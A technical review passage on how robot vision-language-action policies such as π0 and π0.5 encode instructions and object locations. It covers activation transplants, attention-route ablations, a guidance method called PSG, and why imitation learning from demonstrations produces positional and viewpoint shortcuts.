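### Writing an instruction back into the network

In the study that tested π0 with missing and wrong instructions, Li also examined the network's internal states. π0 processes its inputs in layers, and each layer updates a list of numbers, called a hidden state, for every token of the image and the instruction. Li ran π0 on 20 demonstrations of a task and saved the hidden states of the instruction's tokens at every time step. Li then averaged them over all steps and demonstrations, separately for each layer and token. The result is one fixed set of numbers for the task, which Li calls its text latent.

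Li then gave π0 an instruction containing only spaces and added the text latent to the hidden states of those tokens throughout each trial. π0 succeeded in 94% of trials on LIBERO-Object, 82% on Goal and 81% on Spatial, compared with at most 28% with the blank instruction alone.

The text latent stays the same throughout the task, so it can't contain a timetable of movements. It can specify the task, but π0 still has to infer its progress from the images and the arm's readings. Lookup and place retrieval both work this way, but replay without feedback doesn't.

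The label that selects a task can be very crude. Li mapped text latents from early layers to the nearest entries in the model's vocabulary, which gave mostly unreadable strings. The string for picking up the bowl on the stove contained "black" and "stove" among stray symbols and repeated programming terms. With such strings from the third layer, π0 still succeeded in 68% of LIBERO-Spatial trials.

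### Joining two tasks

π0 can learn to put the cream cheese in the bowl, and to put the bowl on the cabinet, and still fail to put the cream cheese on the cabinet. Li built a benchmark of 20 such recombined tasks. In each one, training covers both the place to grasp and the place to release, but no demonstration connects them. π0 succeeded in 9% of trials.

To combine two tasks with text latents T₁ and T₂, Li keeps the new instruction and changes its hidden states h at time step i to

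h + [(1 − α)T₁ + αT₂] − [(1 − α)T₂ + αT₁], with α = i/λ

where λ is normally the average length of a LIBERO task in steps, and α stops growing at 1. Collecting the terms gives

h + (1 − 2α)(T₁ − T₂)

At the start, this adds the full difference between the two tasks, which pushes π0 towards the first. The push shrinks to zero at the halfway point, then grows in the opposite direction, towards the second task.

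Blending raised success on the 20 tasks from 9% to 83%. A simpler method, which switches π0 from the first task's instruction to the second's halfway through, reached 69%, so most of the gain doesn't depend on changing hidden states. In both methods, a person chooses the two tasks, their order and the timing. Li, for example, shortened λ to 14 steps for one task because the bottle stood close to the bowl. These results show that π0 can carry out and connect the parts when a person supplies the plan.

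Storing whole motions can't explain these successes, because after the grasp the arm has to follow a route that appears in no demonstration. They are also somewhat hard to explain by lookup. The second task's recordings don't show the arm setting off from that place with that object in its gripper, so the closest match may not be very close. A policy that can head for a known place from wherever the hand is would not need a close match.

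The same may not be true of other VLAs. When Li switched instructions halfway through, π0-FAST succeeded in 35% of trials, UniVLA in 2% and OpenVLA-OFT in none. OpenVLA-OFT might still have learned whole motions.

### The orange juice in the bottle's place

Eight of the 20 tasks use an object that was never in their scene during training. Li traced the arm's path in four of them, all in the LIBERO-Goal scene. In one, the robot has to put orange juice on the stove. The juice stands where the wine bottle stood in training, and the bottle is within reach, where the cream cheese used to be.

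For the first part of the motion, Li used the text latent for putting the wine bottle on the cabinet, together with the model's numerical encoding of that instruction. The arm went to where the bottle had been in training, picked up the juice and took it to the stove. Across the four tasks, π0 succeeded in 85% of trials. The same pattern held for where the arm released objects. When a basket stood in the stove's old place, the signals for putting something on the stove made the arm drop the object into the basket.

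The arm reused the reach for the bottle, then went to a place where no demonstration had taken the bottle. If π0 had stored only whole motions, the arm should have continued to a place where some demonstration did take it, such as the cabinet. The arm also didn't search for the bottle, although it could have reached it at its new position. The simplest explanation is that π0 ties the words for the bottle to a place and can combine this place with a destination from another task.

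A weakness of the test is that writing the text latent back could have carried the bottle's old position into the new scene. Li recorded the latent while the bottle was at its training place, and Li's analysis suggests that the instruction's hidden states absorb information from the images, mostly about the destination and the arm.

Li moved the targets in LIBERO-Object away from both positions used in training and ran π0, π0-FAST, OpenVLA-OFT and UniVLA without changing their hidden states. All four models scored zero. The hand went to the target's old position, picked up whatever was there and dropped it in the basket.

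### Activations from one task in another

In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) transplanted far more of the network's internal state. They recorded a policy's activations, the numbers its layers output, while it successfully performed task A. Then they started the policy on task B and, at each time step, replaced the activations in certain layers with those from the same step of task A. In π0.5, these were the last two of the 18 layers that generate movements. They reasoned that a policy with a real concept of its task would adapt to the scene in task B, while one that replayed coordinates would follow the path from task A.

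They compared the direction of each command with the corresponding commands in ordinary runs of tasks A and B. The override rate is the share of comparisons in which the command was closer to task A's. The main version leaves out near ties, and the other includes them. The table gives both versions in percent, along with success at task B.

| Model | Override, near ties left out | Override, all cases | Success at task B |
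|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 99.6 | 99.6 | 2.6 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 96.4 | 77.9 | 5.0 |
| X-VLA | 99.8 | 52.8 | 0 |
| GR00T N1.5 | 57.0 | 6.7 | 0 |
| SmolVLA | 52.1 | 52.1 | 0 |

For X-VLA and GR00T N1.5, the second column uses the hand's velocity instead of the command, so the two columns aren't strictly comparable. A sixth model, the older method ACT, provides no evidence because the injection didn't change its output at all.

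GR00T N1.5's result is weak on either measure. Its 57% rate is little evidence because a policy that an injection merely threw off course could easily come out closer to task A about half the time. By velocity, the hand mostly moved as it does in task B, although the policy never completed that task. The 57% is also an average of rates that ranged from 85.6% on LIBERO-Goal to 33.3% on LIBERO-Long. SmolVLA's overall rate is just as close to half, but it was 78.6% when the injection went into the part that generates movements and 25.6% when it went into the vision-language part.

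Grant and colleagues ran most of their controls on π0.5:

- Random numbers of the same overall size gave an override rate of 45.5% in 200 trials.
- A blend with half of task A's activations redirected the arm in 34 of 35 trials, and a blend with a quarter did so in 4 of 35.
- Cutting the fine-tuning data from 1,693 demonstrations to 168 made no difference, with 54 redirections in 54 trials both times.
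- Shuffling the recorded steps lowered the rate from 100% to 87% in one test.

The random-number result shows that the redirection depends on the content of the activations. The shuffling result shows that a high override rate doesn't require the same motion in the same order. Comparing whole paths is a stricter test. The hand's path was closer to task A's in 91% of trials on LIBERO-Goal and 86% on LIBERO-Spatial, but in only 46% of 24 trials on LIBERO-Long. Grant and colleagues attribute the lower rate to injected trials ending early.

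The more serious problem is that the injection comes so late in the network. In an appendix, Grant and colleagues note that π0.5 outputs exactly the recorded command if the program also reuses the random numbers from which flow matching starts. Their simulated trials didn't reuse those numbers, but the experiment still comes close to playing back task A's commands. Even if a policy had located task A's object perfectly in the image, its last layers would hold a movement towards that object's position, and copying them into scene B would send the arm to the same coordinates. We therefore can't tell from the 99.6% whether those coordinates came from memory or from the image.

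In a separate experiment, Grant and colleagues intervened much earlier in the network, near the start of π0.5's vision-language part. They replaced the instruction with filler words and added one fixed direction to the instruction's hidden states. This restored the chosen LIBERO-Goal task in 113 of 150 trials, compared with 12 with the filler words alone and 139 with the true instruction. A direction from another task succeeded in only two. Related edits worked in SmolVLA, X-VLA and GR00T N1.5 but not in OpenVLA-OFT. As in Li's study, a compact label was enough to select a behaviour the policy had learned. The objects were in their usual places, though, so the experiment can't show whether the label selects a place or an object.

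One result from Grant and colleagues seems to contradict the idea that π0.5 ties places to names. When they changed only the object's name in the instruction, the hand's final position did not change significantly, and they conclude that π0.5 doesn't use the name to decide where to go. But *Seeing Is Not Reaching* found that π0.5 usually first closed the gripper where the newly named object had been in training. The final position is a poor measure in LIBERO-Object because every task ends at the basket. That doesn't explain why Grant and colleagues also found no effect in LIBERO-Goal.

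A repeat of the injection on a real UR10e arm used a π0.5 model fine-tuned on 335 demonstrations of seven tasks. In all 26 trials, activations from stacking blocks overrode an instruction to put a soft toy in a bowl. Activations from the toy task overrode the stacking instruction in 18 of 26 trials. Without injection, the arm never switched tasks.

Next, they moved the injected task's target object by 10 to 15 cm. In all 50 trials, the hand went to the recorded position and closed there, on the wrong block or on nothing. But when π0.5 ran without injection and received that task's instruction, it reached the moved object. The fixed coordinates therefore came from the injected recording, and this version of π0.5 could follow an object over a distance that often causes policies to fail in LIBERO. Even in LIBERO, π0.5 makes some use of the object's new position. When *Seeing Is Not Reaching*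 blocked the pathway that links the instruction to the image, correct reaches for moved targets fell from 29 to 0 in 200 trials.

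## Can a policy locate the moved object and still reach for its old place?

When the target swaps places with another object, π0.5 usually closes its gripper at the target's training place, but it sometimes reaches the target itself. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* examines the network's internals to find out why. Robot training may have destroyed the vision-language model's ability to locate a named object. The ability may also have survived without affecting the arm, or it may affect the arm but be overridden by a stronger influence.

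### Where an object's name points in the image

The tokens in these networks exchange information through attention. In each layer, a token takes in a weighted average of information from other tokens, with weights that add up to one. The researchers measured the weights from the tokens of an object's name, such as "wine bottle", to the 256 patches of the scene camera's image. They divided the weight on the object's patches by the average over all patches, so a score of 1 means that the object's patches get only average weight.

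In an ordinary scene, a high attention score could mean that the model links the name to the object or only to the object's usual place. To distinguish the two, the team moved nine objects to six new places each. They measured attention first in PaliGemma, the vision-language model on which π0, π0-FAST and π0.5 are built, then in those three policies after robot pretraining, and again after fine-tuning on LIBERO.

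PaliGemma's attention followed the moved objects, and so did π0.5's, both after robot pretraining and after fine-tuning. After fine-tuning, π0.5 scored 6.4 on average. When the wine bottle moved, the share of attention from its name to its new position rose from 0 to 30%. For each of the other eight objects, at most 2% of the name's attention stayed on the training position. π0 and π0-FAST already scored below 1 after robot pretraining, and after fine-tuning π0 scored 0.8 and π0-FAST scored 1.2. The policies therefore diverged before they were trained on any LIBERO demonstrations.

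π0.5's score also depends on the name. When the instruction named a different object in the scene, attention to the same patches fell to 1.3 times the average, so the moved object didn't score highly just because it stood out.

π0.5's arm mostly returned to the training place even though attention from the object's name pointed to the moved object. An attention weight shows where a token takes information from, but not what the information is or whether it affects the movement. The memorized place also seems to attract some attention. In scenes where only the request changed, the requested object scored 4.5, and whatever stood at its training place scored 2.3.

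### Information that a policy holds but doesn't follow

Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) studied the same gap in *Encoded but Not in Control* using probes, simple classifiers trained to read a fact from a network's hidden states. In each of ten LIBERO-Object scenes, they requested each of the six objects in turn. A probe could identify the requested object almost perfectly from the hidden states of the instruction's tokens in both π0.5 and GR00T N1.7. But when the instruction named a different object from the scene's original target, π0.5 still went for the original target in 86.5% of trials and GR00T N1.7 in 96.5%.

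The probe's high accuracy is less surprising than it sounds, because the instruction contains the object's name. It shows only that the network has kept the name, not that it has found the object in the image. Jiang and colleagues also report that fine-tuning made the probed hidden states vary more with the scene and less with the requested object, but they do not claim that this change causes the failures.

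π0.5's 86.5% seems to conflict with the gripper data in *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, where π0.5 usually went to the requested object's training place. Some of the difference could come from the choice of requests. The suite has only two training places, so the original target often stands where the requested object used to be, and both shortcuts then lead to it. That probably can't explain a figure as high as 86.5%, and the two teams may have used different fine-tuned versions.

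Jiang and colleagues also show an example where the request changes from tomato sauce to BBQ sauce and π0.5's attention stays on the tomato sauce. BBQ sauce may be a special case, so this example is only limited evidence against the idea that attention follows the named object. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* compared five objects in swap scenes, and BBQ sauce was the only one that got more attention under another object's name than under its own.

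### Closing one route at a time

The researchers had to intervene in the network to find out whether the arm uses the object's location. π0.5 generates its movements from action tokens, which read both the image tokens and the instruction tokens. The instruction can affect the movement by two routes. On the image route, the image tokens read the instruction, and the action tokens then read the image tokens. On the direct route, the action tokens read the instruction tokens.

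To close a route, the team set the relevant attention weights to zero in every layer and left the images and the instruction unchanged. They checked that closed routes carried no information. Reordering the words of the instruction didn't change the image tokens when the image route was closed, and replacing the instruction tokens' internal values didn't change the predicted movement when the direct route was closed.

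The main experiment was the swap test on five LIBERO-Object tasks, with 200 trials per condition. The table shows where the gripper first closed and how many trials succeeded.

| Model | Route closed | Moved target | Target's training place | Other training place | Elsewhere | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | None | 29 | 119 | 14 | 38 | 15 |
| π0.5 | Image | 0 | 112 | 33 | 55 | 5 |
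| π0.5 | Direct | 64 | 61 | 41 | 34 | 81 |
| π0.5 | Both | 4 | 86 | 74 | 36 | 8 |
| π0 | None | 0 | 197 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| π0 | Image | 0 | 126 | 72 | 2 | 22 |
| π0 | Direct | 0 | 198 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

The first column of counts leaves out the two tasks in which the swap puts the target at the suite's other training place, because a grasp there could reflect a shortcut. Including them would raise the unmodified π0.5's count from 29 reaches to 43. The 42 in the comparison of six policies came from a separate run of the same trials.

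Closing the image route cut π0.5's reaches to the target from 29 to none, so the policy was using the target's location as well as encoding it. Closing the direct route raised the reaches to 64, so that route had been reducing them. In a repeat with 250 trials per condition, π0.5 reached for the target 35 times with both routes open, never with the image route closed, and 71 times with the direct route closed.

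In the original scenes, π0.5 still reached the target in 199 of 200 trials with the direct route closed. The object is at its memorized place in those scenes, so the two routes don't conflict.

General damage to the network from closing a route is unlikely to explain why the swap test produced no reaches. π0.5 with its image route closed still reached the target in 213 of 250 trials in the original scenes. The swap test also produced no reaches when the researchers hid only the target's name from the image tokens and left the rest of the instruction available.

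They also replaced or removed the instruction on the direct route while the image tokens still received the correct one. In the alphabet soup task, the gripper closed at the soup's training place in 29 of 50 trials with the correct instruction on the direct route, but in 9 with another object's instruction or none. In the orange juice task, another object's instruction sent the arm to that object's training place in 16 of 50 trials, and the arm never went there with the correct instruction or none. These results are the most direct evidence that the route can carry a memorized place, but they cover only two tasks.

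### Why half of the trials still fail

The figure of 64 in 200 understates the effect of closing the direct route, because the total includes 80 trials from two tasks that can never count as reaches under the strict rule. In the other three tasks, reaches rose from 29 to 64 of 120, or from 24% to 53%. Counting every grasp of the target in all five tasks gives a similar result, a rise from 43 to 104 of 200.

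About half of the trials still fail. Closing the direct route reduced the number of times the policy reached for the target's training position from 119 to 61, so roughly half of these reaches don't depend on that route.

With both routes blocked, the action tokens get no information from the instruction, but the gripper still closed at one of the two training places in 160 of 200 trials. Either the images alone lead π0.5 to these places, or it has a general tendency to go there.

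π0 shows that the image route doesn't always help to find the target. Closing its direct route had almost no effect. Closing its image route sent 72 trials to the other training place, so that route had been helping π0 choose between the two memorized places. The paper calls the image route the "grounding pathway", which suits π0.5 better than π0.

### How separate are the two routes?

The direct route may also carry image information, because π0.5's instruction tokens can attend to the image tokens before the action tokens attend to the instruction tokens. Swann, Papillon and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Analysis of Robot Foundation Models Enables Efficiency Gains*, found evidence of this by copying activations from one run of a policy into another.

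In one comparison, two runs had the same instruction, such as to pick up the apple, but the apple and the banana had swapped places. Copying the instruction tokens' later activations from one run to the other redirected the arm to the other side of the table. Because the instruction was identical in both runs, these tokens must have contained a location taken from the image. In π0.5, the image tokens also held the target's location. The study used 13 pairs of objects, each with two possible locations, and examined only the first moment of each trial.

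Closing the direct route therefore removes some information about where objects are now, along with whatever the policy has memorized. The swap test shows only that the route's overall effect was harmful.

Shi, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-Trace*, also blocked the flow of information within π0.5, but with the objects in their usual places. One intervention blocked all information flow between image and instruction tokens, in both directions. The table shows success rates in percent, from 200 trials per suite.

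| Blocked in π0.5 | Object | Goal | Spatial | Long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 99.5 | 96.0 | 98.5 | 93.5 |
| Direct route | 98.0 | 96.5 | 99.0 | 39.0 |
| Exchange between image and instruction | 71.5 | 11.5 | 77.0 | 0.0 |
| Both | 46.0 | 10.5 | 70.5 | 71.5 |

The Goal scores are the most informative because the scene doesn't determine the task there. Without the direct route, π0.5 still succeeded in 96.5% of trials, so the image route is enough for it to identify which of the ten tasks to do. With the exchange blocked, it scored about what a policy without an instruction should achieve, although the action tokens could still attend to the instruction. It should have scored much higher if the direct route could retrieve memorized places by itself. The direct route may need instruction tokens that have attended to the image, which would fit the results of Swann and colleagues.

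If blocking a connection lowers success to zero, that doesn't prove the connection carried something essential. On LIBERO-Long, blocking the exchange between image and instruction tokens lowered π0.5's success to zero, but blocking the direct route from instruction to action tokens as well raised it to 71.5%. Losing access to the instruction can't have given π0.5 more information. The instruction tokens, cut off from the image, probably had unfamiliar values that misled the action tokens. Shi and colleagues also caution against equating failures caused by such cuts with a policy's natural failures.

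OpenVLA, by contrast, scored zero on all four suites when its action tokens could not attend to the text. Its image tokens come before the instruction and can't attend to it, so the instruction can't reach the action tokens through them.

### From two cuts to a correction

*Seeing Is Not Reaching* turns the cuts into a method for changing π0.5's movements without further training, called Pathway-Separated Guidance (PSG). π0.5 produces each action chunk A by flow matching, in ten steps of the form

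A ← A + δv

where v is the predicted direction of change and δ the step size. At every step, PSG also computes what v would be with each route closed. The effect of a route is the difference that closing it makes:

g = v − v(image route closed)

d = v − v(direct route closed)

PSG then replaces v with

ṽ = v + a·g − b·d

which strengthens the image route's effect and weakens the direct route's. The researchers set b = 1. Substituting the definition of d then cancels v and leaves

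ṽ = v(direct route closed) + a·g

So PSG runs the policy with its direct route closed and adds a multiple of the image route's effect, with the multiplier a set to 5. For this purpose, PSG closes the image route only partly, by stopping the scene camera's tokens from reading the nouns in the instruction. It leaves the gripper's command unchanged.

An example with invented numbers shows why both terms can be necessary. Suppose positive values move the arm towards the target and negative values move it towards where the target was in training. The normal prediction is v = −2. Closing the image route would change it to −3, and closing the direct route would change it to −0.5, so g = −2 − (−3) = 1 and d = −2 − (−0.5) = −1.5. Closing the direct route alone would therefore still send the arm the wrong way. PSG gives −0.5 + 5 × 1 = 4.5, which moves the arm towards the target.

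An earlier method, CAG, strengthens the effect of the whole instruction. If the two effects add up, that effect is g + d, or −0.5 in this example, so strengthening it pushes the arm further towards the old place. Similarly, π0.5 reached the alphabet soup in 21 of 50 swap trials without CAG and in only 5 with it.

The table compares the two methods, in percent. All rows except the first give task success.

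| Test | π0.5 | With CAG | With PSG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swap test, Object: first grasp on the target | 22.0 | 26.6 | 52.6 |
| Swap test, Object | 16.6 | 16.4 | 40.8 |
| Swap test, Goal | 33.2 | 26.6 | 40.8 |
| Swap test, Spatial | 45.2 | 45.8 | 52.4 |
| New request, three suites | 29.6 | 32.1 | 34.3 |
| LIBERO-Plus, changed layout | 85.8 | 75.9 | 82.5 |
| Ordinary LIBERO | 96.7 | 87.7 | 95.2 |

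The gain on the Object suite comes partly from tuning, because the team chose a and b on tasks and starting states that also appear in the test. In the 280 trials where neither the task nor the starting state had been used for tuning, success rose from 13.9% to 28.2%. The exact value of a matters little, since values from 1 to 8 all gave between 98 and 107 reaches in a separate set of 200 trials.

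In those trials, π0.5 alone reached the target 42 times and succeeded 33 times. Removing only the direct route's effect raised those counts to 75 and 58, strengthening only the image route's effect raised them to 89 and 52, and doing both raised them to 105 and 84.

PSG needs a second pass over the images and instruction for each chunk, and three evaluations of the movement generator per step instead of one. A prediction takes about 0.25 seconds on a single graphics card, up from about 0.16. π0.5 carries out five movements before it predicts again. At LIBERO's 20 commands a second, those movements also take 0.25 seconds, so a real robot running at that rate would have no time to spare.

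### Where the correction fails

The gain from PSG varied widely between objects. In the swap test, π0.5 never reached the milk without PSG but reached it in 46 of 50 trials with PSG. It never reached the BBQ sauce, the ketchup or the salad dressing with or without PSG, and it reached the tomato sauce once. The weak name attention may explain the result for the BBQ sauce, since PSG can only strengthen a signal that the network already produces. With PSG, π0, whose name attention doesn't follow moved objects, reached the target in 6 of 500 trials and never completed the task.

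Reaching the object isn't always enough to complete the task, either. With PSG, π0.5 first closed its gripper on the orange juice in all 50 trials but put the juice in the basket in only 7.

Distance also limits PSG. The team moved three objects in LIBERO-Goal and left the places they had occupied in training empty. For moves of more than 30 cm, PSG raised the share of trials in which the policy reached the target from 24% to 50%, and the share in which it succeeded from 6% to 13%. When the team replaced the image route's effect with a push towards the target's true position, information that PSG does not use, π0.5 reached the target in 81% of trials but completed the task in only 18%.

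## Why does training on demonstrations produce these shortcuts?

If an object is in the same place in every demonstration, a policy that learns to go to that place makes the same movements as one that learns to go to the object, so both receive the same training penalty.

### Two rules with the same loss

In every demonstration, a cup stands 20 cm in front of the robot and the person moves the hand 20 cm forward. A very simple policy finds whatever looks like a cup, reads its distance x from the image, and moves the hand by

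a = wx + b

Training chooses w and b. The squared error on each demonstration is (20w + b − 20)², which is zero whenever 20w + b = 20.

| Rule | w | b | Training loss | Movement when the cup is at 30 cm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the thing that looks like a cup | 1 | 0 | 0 | 30 cm |
| Go to the usual place | 0 | 20 | 0 | 20 cm |
| Half of each | 0.5 | 10 | 0 | 25 cm |

More demonstrations of this kind wouldn't help, because each one repeats the same equation, so the values of w and b depend on the training procedure. Gradient descent changes the weights in small steps that reduce the loss. If both weights start at zero and distances are in centimetres, it ends at w = 0.998 and b = 0.05, and the policy follows the cup almost perfectly. With the same distances in metres, it ends at w = 0.04 and b = 0.19, and the hand moves only 20.4 cm towards a cup at 30 cm. Weights on larger inputs get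 larger updates, so changing the units is enough to make the policy mostly ignore the cup's position.

LIBERO's starting positions do vary a little. If the cup can start anywhere within 2.5 cm of its usual distance, the place rule has an average squared error of 2.1 cm² and the cup rule still has none, so the cup rule now fits the data slightly better. But a policy that makes 90% of the correction has an error of just 0.02 cm², so learning the last tenth would barely reduce the error. If the cup could start anywhere within 20 cm, the place rule's error would be 133 cm² and the 90% policy's would be 1.3 cm².

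Varying the training scenes more widely doesn't always prevent shortcuts. *CIVIL* (2025) describes a coffee-making robot whose training scenes always have a bowl next to the cup. If the bowl is always 10 cm to the right of the cup, a policy can find the bowl and aim 10 cm to its left, with zero training loss wherever the pair is placed. Only demonstrations that move the cup without the bowl can distinguish this rule from finding the cup directly.

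### Many small datasets in one

*Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (Xing, Luo et al., 2025) argues that the large collections used for pretraining also link backgrounds to tasks. It examines 27 sub-datasets of Open X-Embodiment, which pools more than a million recorded episodes from many laboratories and supplied training data for OpenVLA and π0. Each sub-dataset tends to have its own few scenes, camera positions and tasks, so the background can reveal which sub-dataset an image comes from and narrow down the task.

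To measure this, Xing and colleagues converted the first image of each episode into a list of numbers with pretrained vision networks. They scaled each list to length one and defined the similarity of two images at distance d as exp(−td²), where t sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. They then defined

diversity = 1 / (average similarity within a sub-dataset)

disparity = 1 / (average similarity between different sub-datasets)

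A collection is fragmented when disparity is high and diversity is low, so that its parts form tight, separate clusters.

Every sub-dataset had much lower diversity than common image collections such as ImageNet. Even DROID, a newer robot dataset designed for variety, was several orders of magnitude lower. The exponential in the diversity measure exaggerates this gap. At t = 20, the value used in the comparison, raising the squared distance between every pair of images from 0.5 to 1 multiplies diversity by about 22,000.

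Only 165 of the 182,158 tasks occur in more than one sub-dataset, and only 13 of the 351 pairs of sub-datasets (3.7%) share any task. Some tasks counted as different may be the same task in different words.

A single sub-dataset can be fragmented too. In one from Berkeley, the background changed as people moved around the laboratory, and these changes coincided with changes of task. In another, Language Table, only the lighting changed, independently of the task. Its images also form clusters, but a policy can't use them as a shortcut to identify the task.

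### The formal argument

Let u stand for the factors that should determine the movement, such as the object's position and the instruction, and v for those that shouldn't, such as viewpoint and background. Xing and colleagues measure how strongly the two go together with normalized mutual information,

Ī = 2I(u, v) / [H(u) + H(v)]

H is entropy, the number of bits needed to specify a factor, and I is the number of bits one factor reveals about the other. Ī is 0 when u and v are independent and 1 when each determines the other.

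The argument assumes two sub-datasets of equal weight, with u and v independent inside each. If the two have no values of u or v in common, then

Ī = 4 / (C + 4)

where C is the sum of the four entropies, one for u and one for v in each sub-dataset. The formula follows from the fact that v always reveals the sub-dataset, which is exactly one bit about u. With one viewpoint and one task in each sub-dataset, C = 0 and Ī = 1. With four equally common viewpoints and four equally common tasks in each, every entropy is 2 bits, so C = 8 and Ī = 1/3. The viewpoint still gives away the sub-dataset, but that only narrows eight tasks to four. Diversity of this kind dilutes the shortcut without removing it.

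For sub-datasets that overlap, the paper gives an upper limit,

Ī ≤ 1 − C / (C + 4 − K)

K is the sum of four shares. For each of the two sub-datasets, it includes the share of the data whose u value appears in both sub-datasets and the share whose v value does. K ranges from 0, when there is no overlap, to 4, when the overlap is complete and the limit is zero.

This second result is wrong as stated. Suppose 99% of the demonstrations in one sub-dataset use viewpoint A and 99% perform task A, while in the other sub-dataset, 99% use viewpoint B and 99% perform task B. Both viewpoints and both tasks occur in both sub-datasets, so K = 4 and the formula gives Ī = 0, but the actual value is 0.86. The proof drops terms that vanish only if the shared values are equally common in both sub-datasets. A few demonstrations from the other camera lower Ī much less than the formula predicts.

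The assumption of independence within each sub-dataset is also doubtful, since the Berkeley data violate it. The general idea holds despite both problems, because a cue that predicts the task can still serve as a shortcut.

Xing and colleagues also suggest why policies favour images over words. In a linear model, the first updates are larger for weights on inputs that vary on a larger scale, so a length recorded in centimetres gets larger updates than the same length in metres. In Open X-Embodiment, images differ widely between sub-datasets, while instructions differ little. It is a hypothesis that the same effect occurs in large networks.

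### Ten viewpoints, no successes

The controlled experiments use LIBERO-Spatial with one of its two bowls removed, so a policy only has to find the remaining bowl. Xing and colleagues split the tasks into two groups, each with its own bowl positions and range of camera angles, then tested the policies with each group's bowl positions paired with the other group's camera angles. They trained Diffusion Policy and MiniVLA, a smaller relative of OpenVLA, from scratch, and fine-tuned a pretrained π0.

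All three models at first relied completely on the viewpoint. They started to succeed when each group covered a wider range of angles, or when the two ranges were closer together. More bowl positions per group helped the two VLAs but not Diffusion Policy, which receives no instruction. Xing and colleagues chose different camera settings for each model to find the point where its behaviour changed, so the results can't be used to rank the models.

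In one experiment, more varied viewpoints also did harm. When MiniVLA was trained on ten tasks filmed from two viewpoints, it had some success on pairings of task and viewpoint that it had not seen in training. When each task was filmed from a different viewpoint, its success fell to zero on the same test positions and viewpoints.

Varied training data can do harm when the variation differs systematically by task, because the policy can use it to identify the task. Identifying one of ten tasks takes 3.3 bits. If five tasks share each of two viewpoints, the viewpoint supplies one bit, and the policy has to get the rest from the bowl or the instruction. If every task has its own viewpoint, the viewpoint supplies all 3.3 bits, and the policy can fit the demonstrations without using the bowl or the instruction. If each of ten viewpoints covered all ten tasks, the viewpoint would supply no information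 about the task.

Xing and colleagues repeated the two-group design on a real arm. They recorded 20 demonstrations of putting a tissue bag on a plate, all from the left camera, and 20 of putting a snack bag there, all from the right. Both bags were on the table each time. They then swapped the cameras and tested each fine-tuned π0 model in ten trials per condition. People watched the videos and scored each trial from 0 (no shortcut) to 1 (clear shortcut).

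| Fine-tuning data for π0 | Shortcut score | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Two bags, one camera each | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| The same, plus a third object seen from both cameras | 0 | 0.75 |
| The same two bags, plus artificial images from the other viewpoint | 0.15 | 0.55 |

The third object's demonstrations never showed either bag from the missing camera, but they meant that π0 could no longer identify the task from the viewpoint alone, because each camera now appeared with two tasks. They also added training data, which may account for part of the gain. However, the artificial images also reduced the shortcut, and they added no new robot movements.

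Xing and colleagues recommend holding unimportant factors fixed and varying the important ones independently. If the camera never moves, for example, a policy can't learn to identify the task from the viewpoint. But the policy also never trains on any other viewpoint, and moving the camera is one of the most damaging changes in LIBERO-Plus.

### The brake light

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) described a related problem before VLAs existed. In its example, a network learns to drive from images of the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The network can predict most braking from the light, although the light is an effect of braking. When the network drives, it doesn't brake for a pedestrian, because the light is off until it brakes. A network given only the road images has to base its braking on them, and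 drives better.

de Haan and colleagues call this causal misidentification. Its telltale sign is that extra information makes the policy worse. They produced the effect in simple control tasks and Atari games by adding the previous action to the input. In Pong, the policy with this extra input predicted held-out demonstrations better and played worse. They also cite an earlier driving experiment in which a network that received the car's past path predicted the demonstrations better, but drove about half as far and had nearly twice as many collisions.

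*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) describes a common special case of these shortcuts, the copycat problem, in which a policy relies on previous actions. π0's failures at new table heights show the same sign of a shortcut, since removing the height reading restored success.

Both accounts describe a policy that relies on a cue that accompanies the right action without causing it, but they differ on when the policy should fail. A policy that relies on the brake light can fail on an unchanged road, because its own actions change whether the light comes on. The robot's actions don't move a fixed scene camera, so a policy that relies on the viewpoint can score well as long as each task's viewpoint stays the same. VLAs' high scores on ordinary LIBERO and low scores after a swap fit the second pattern better.

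The recommended fixes also differ. de Haan and colleagues keep the demonstrations and look for the right inputs. They train one network while hiding random inputs, then test different subsets of inputs and keep the one that earns the most reward or best matches an expert's actions. In Pong, this kept the ball and paddles and discarded the printed digit that showed the last action. *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (2023) finds misleading inputs by changing the starting state, with no rewards or expert queries, and tests this on two simple control tasks. Xing and colleagues instead change the demonstrations so that the cue no longer predicts the task.

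Hiding an input can't fix the instruction shortcut, because the policy needs the object's name. The name is misleading only because each object had one usual place in the demonstrations. In Xing and colleagues' terms, the name and the place are both task-relevant, so their division into u and v doesn't cover this case directly. The same reasoning applies, though, because a policy can't learn to distinguish a name from a place if the demonstrations never separate them.

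*Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested GR00T N1.6 after recombining positions and colours. The policy went for the right object in every trial when the instruction named a position, but in only 5% of trials when it named a colour. Guessing would give 50%, so the policy was systematically wrong. The paper attributes this to the word "red" triggering a learned downward movement, whatever the camera showed.

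### Is fine-tuning to blame?

In their controlled experiments, Xing and colleagues changed only the demonstrations of the test tasks. The results show that narrow task data are enough to create a shortcut and that π0's pretraining doesn't prevent it. The paper's title and dataset analysis point to the pretraining data as a cause, but the experiments don't show that Open X-Embodiment causes shortcuts. The more direct evidence for this is an illustrated case in which three policies trained on Open X-Embodiment, without fine-tuning, were told to put a spoon on a towel, a task from one sub-dataset. All three consistently tried to pick up a Coke can, a task found only in another sub-dataset.

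Huang, Shao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Breaking Lock-In* that fine-tuning produces these shortcuts. They fine-tuned the base version of π0.5 on 80 to 100 demonstrations per task. After learning only to stack a blue block on a green one, an ordinarily fine-tuned policy repeated that movement when told to stack the green block on the blue one. They then added a penalty for moving the vision encoder's weights away from their pretrained values. The table gives successes in 20 trials with and without the penalty. Both versions also use a correction at test time that contrasts the new instruction with the trained one.

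| Test | Encoder free to change | Encoder held near its pretrained weights |
|---|---|---|
| Moka pot in a new place | 4 | 16 |
| Reversed stacking order | 7 | 19 |
| Different food requested | 2 | 17 |

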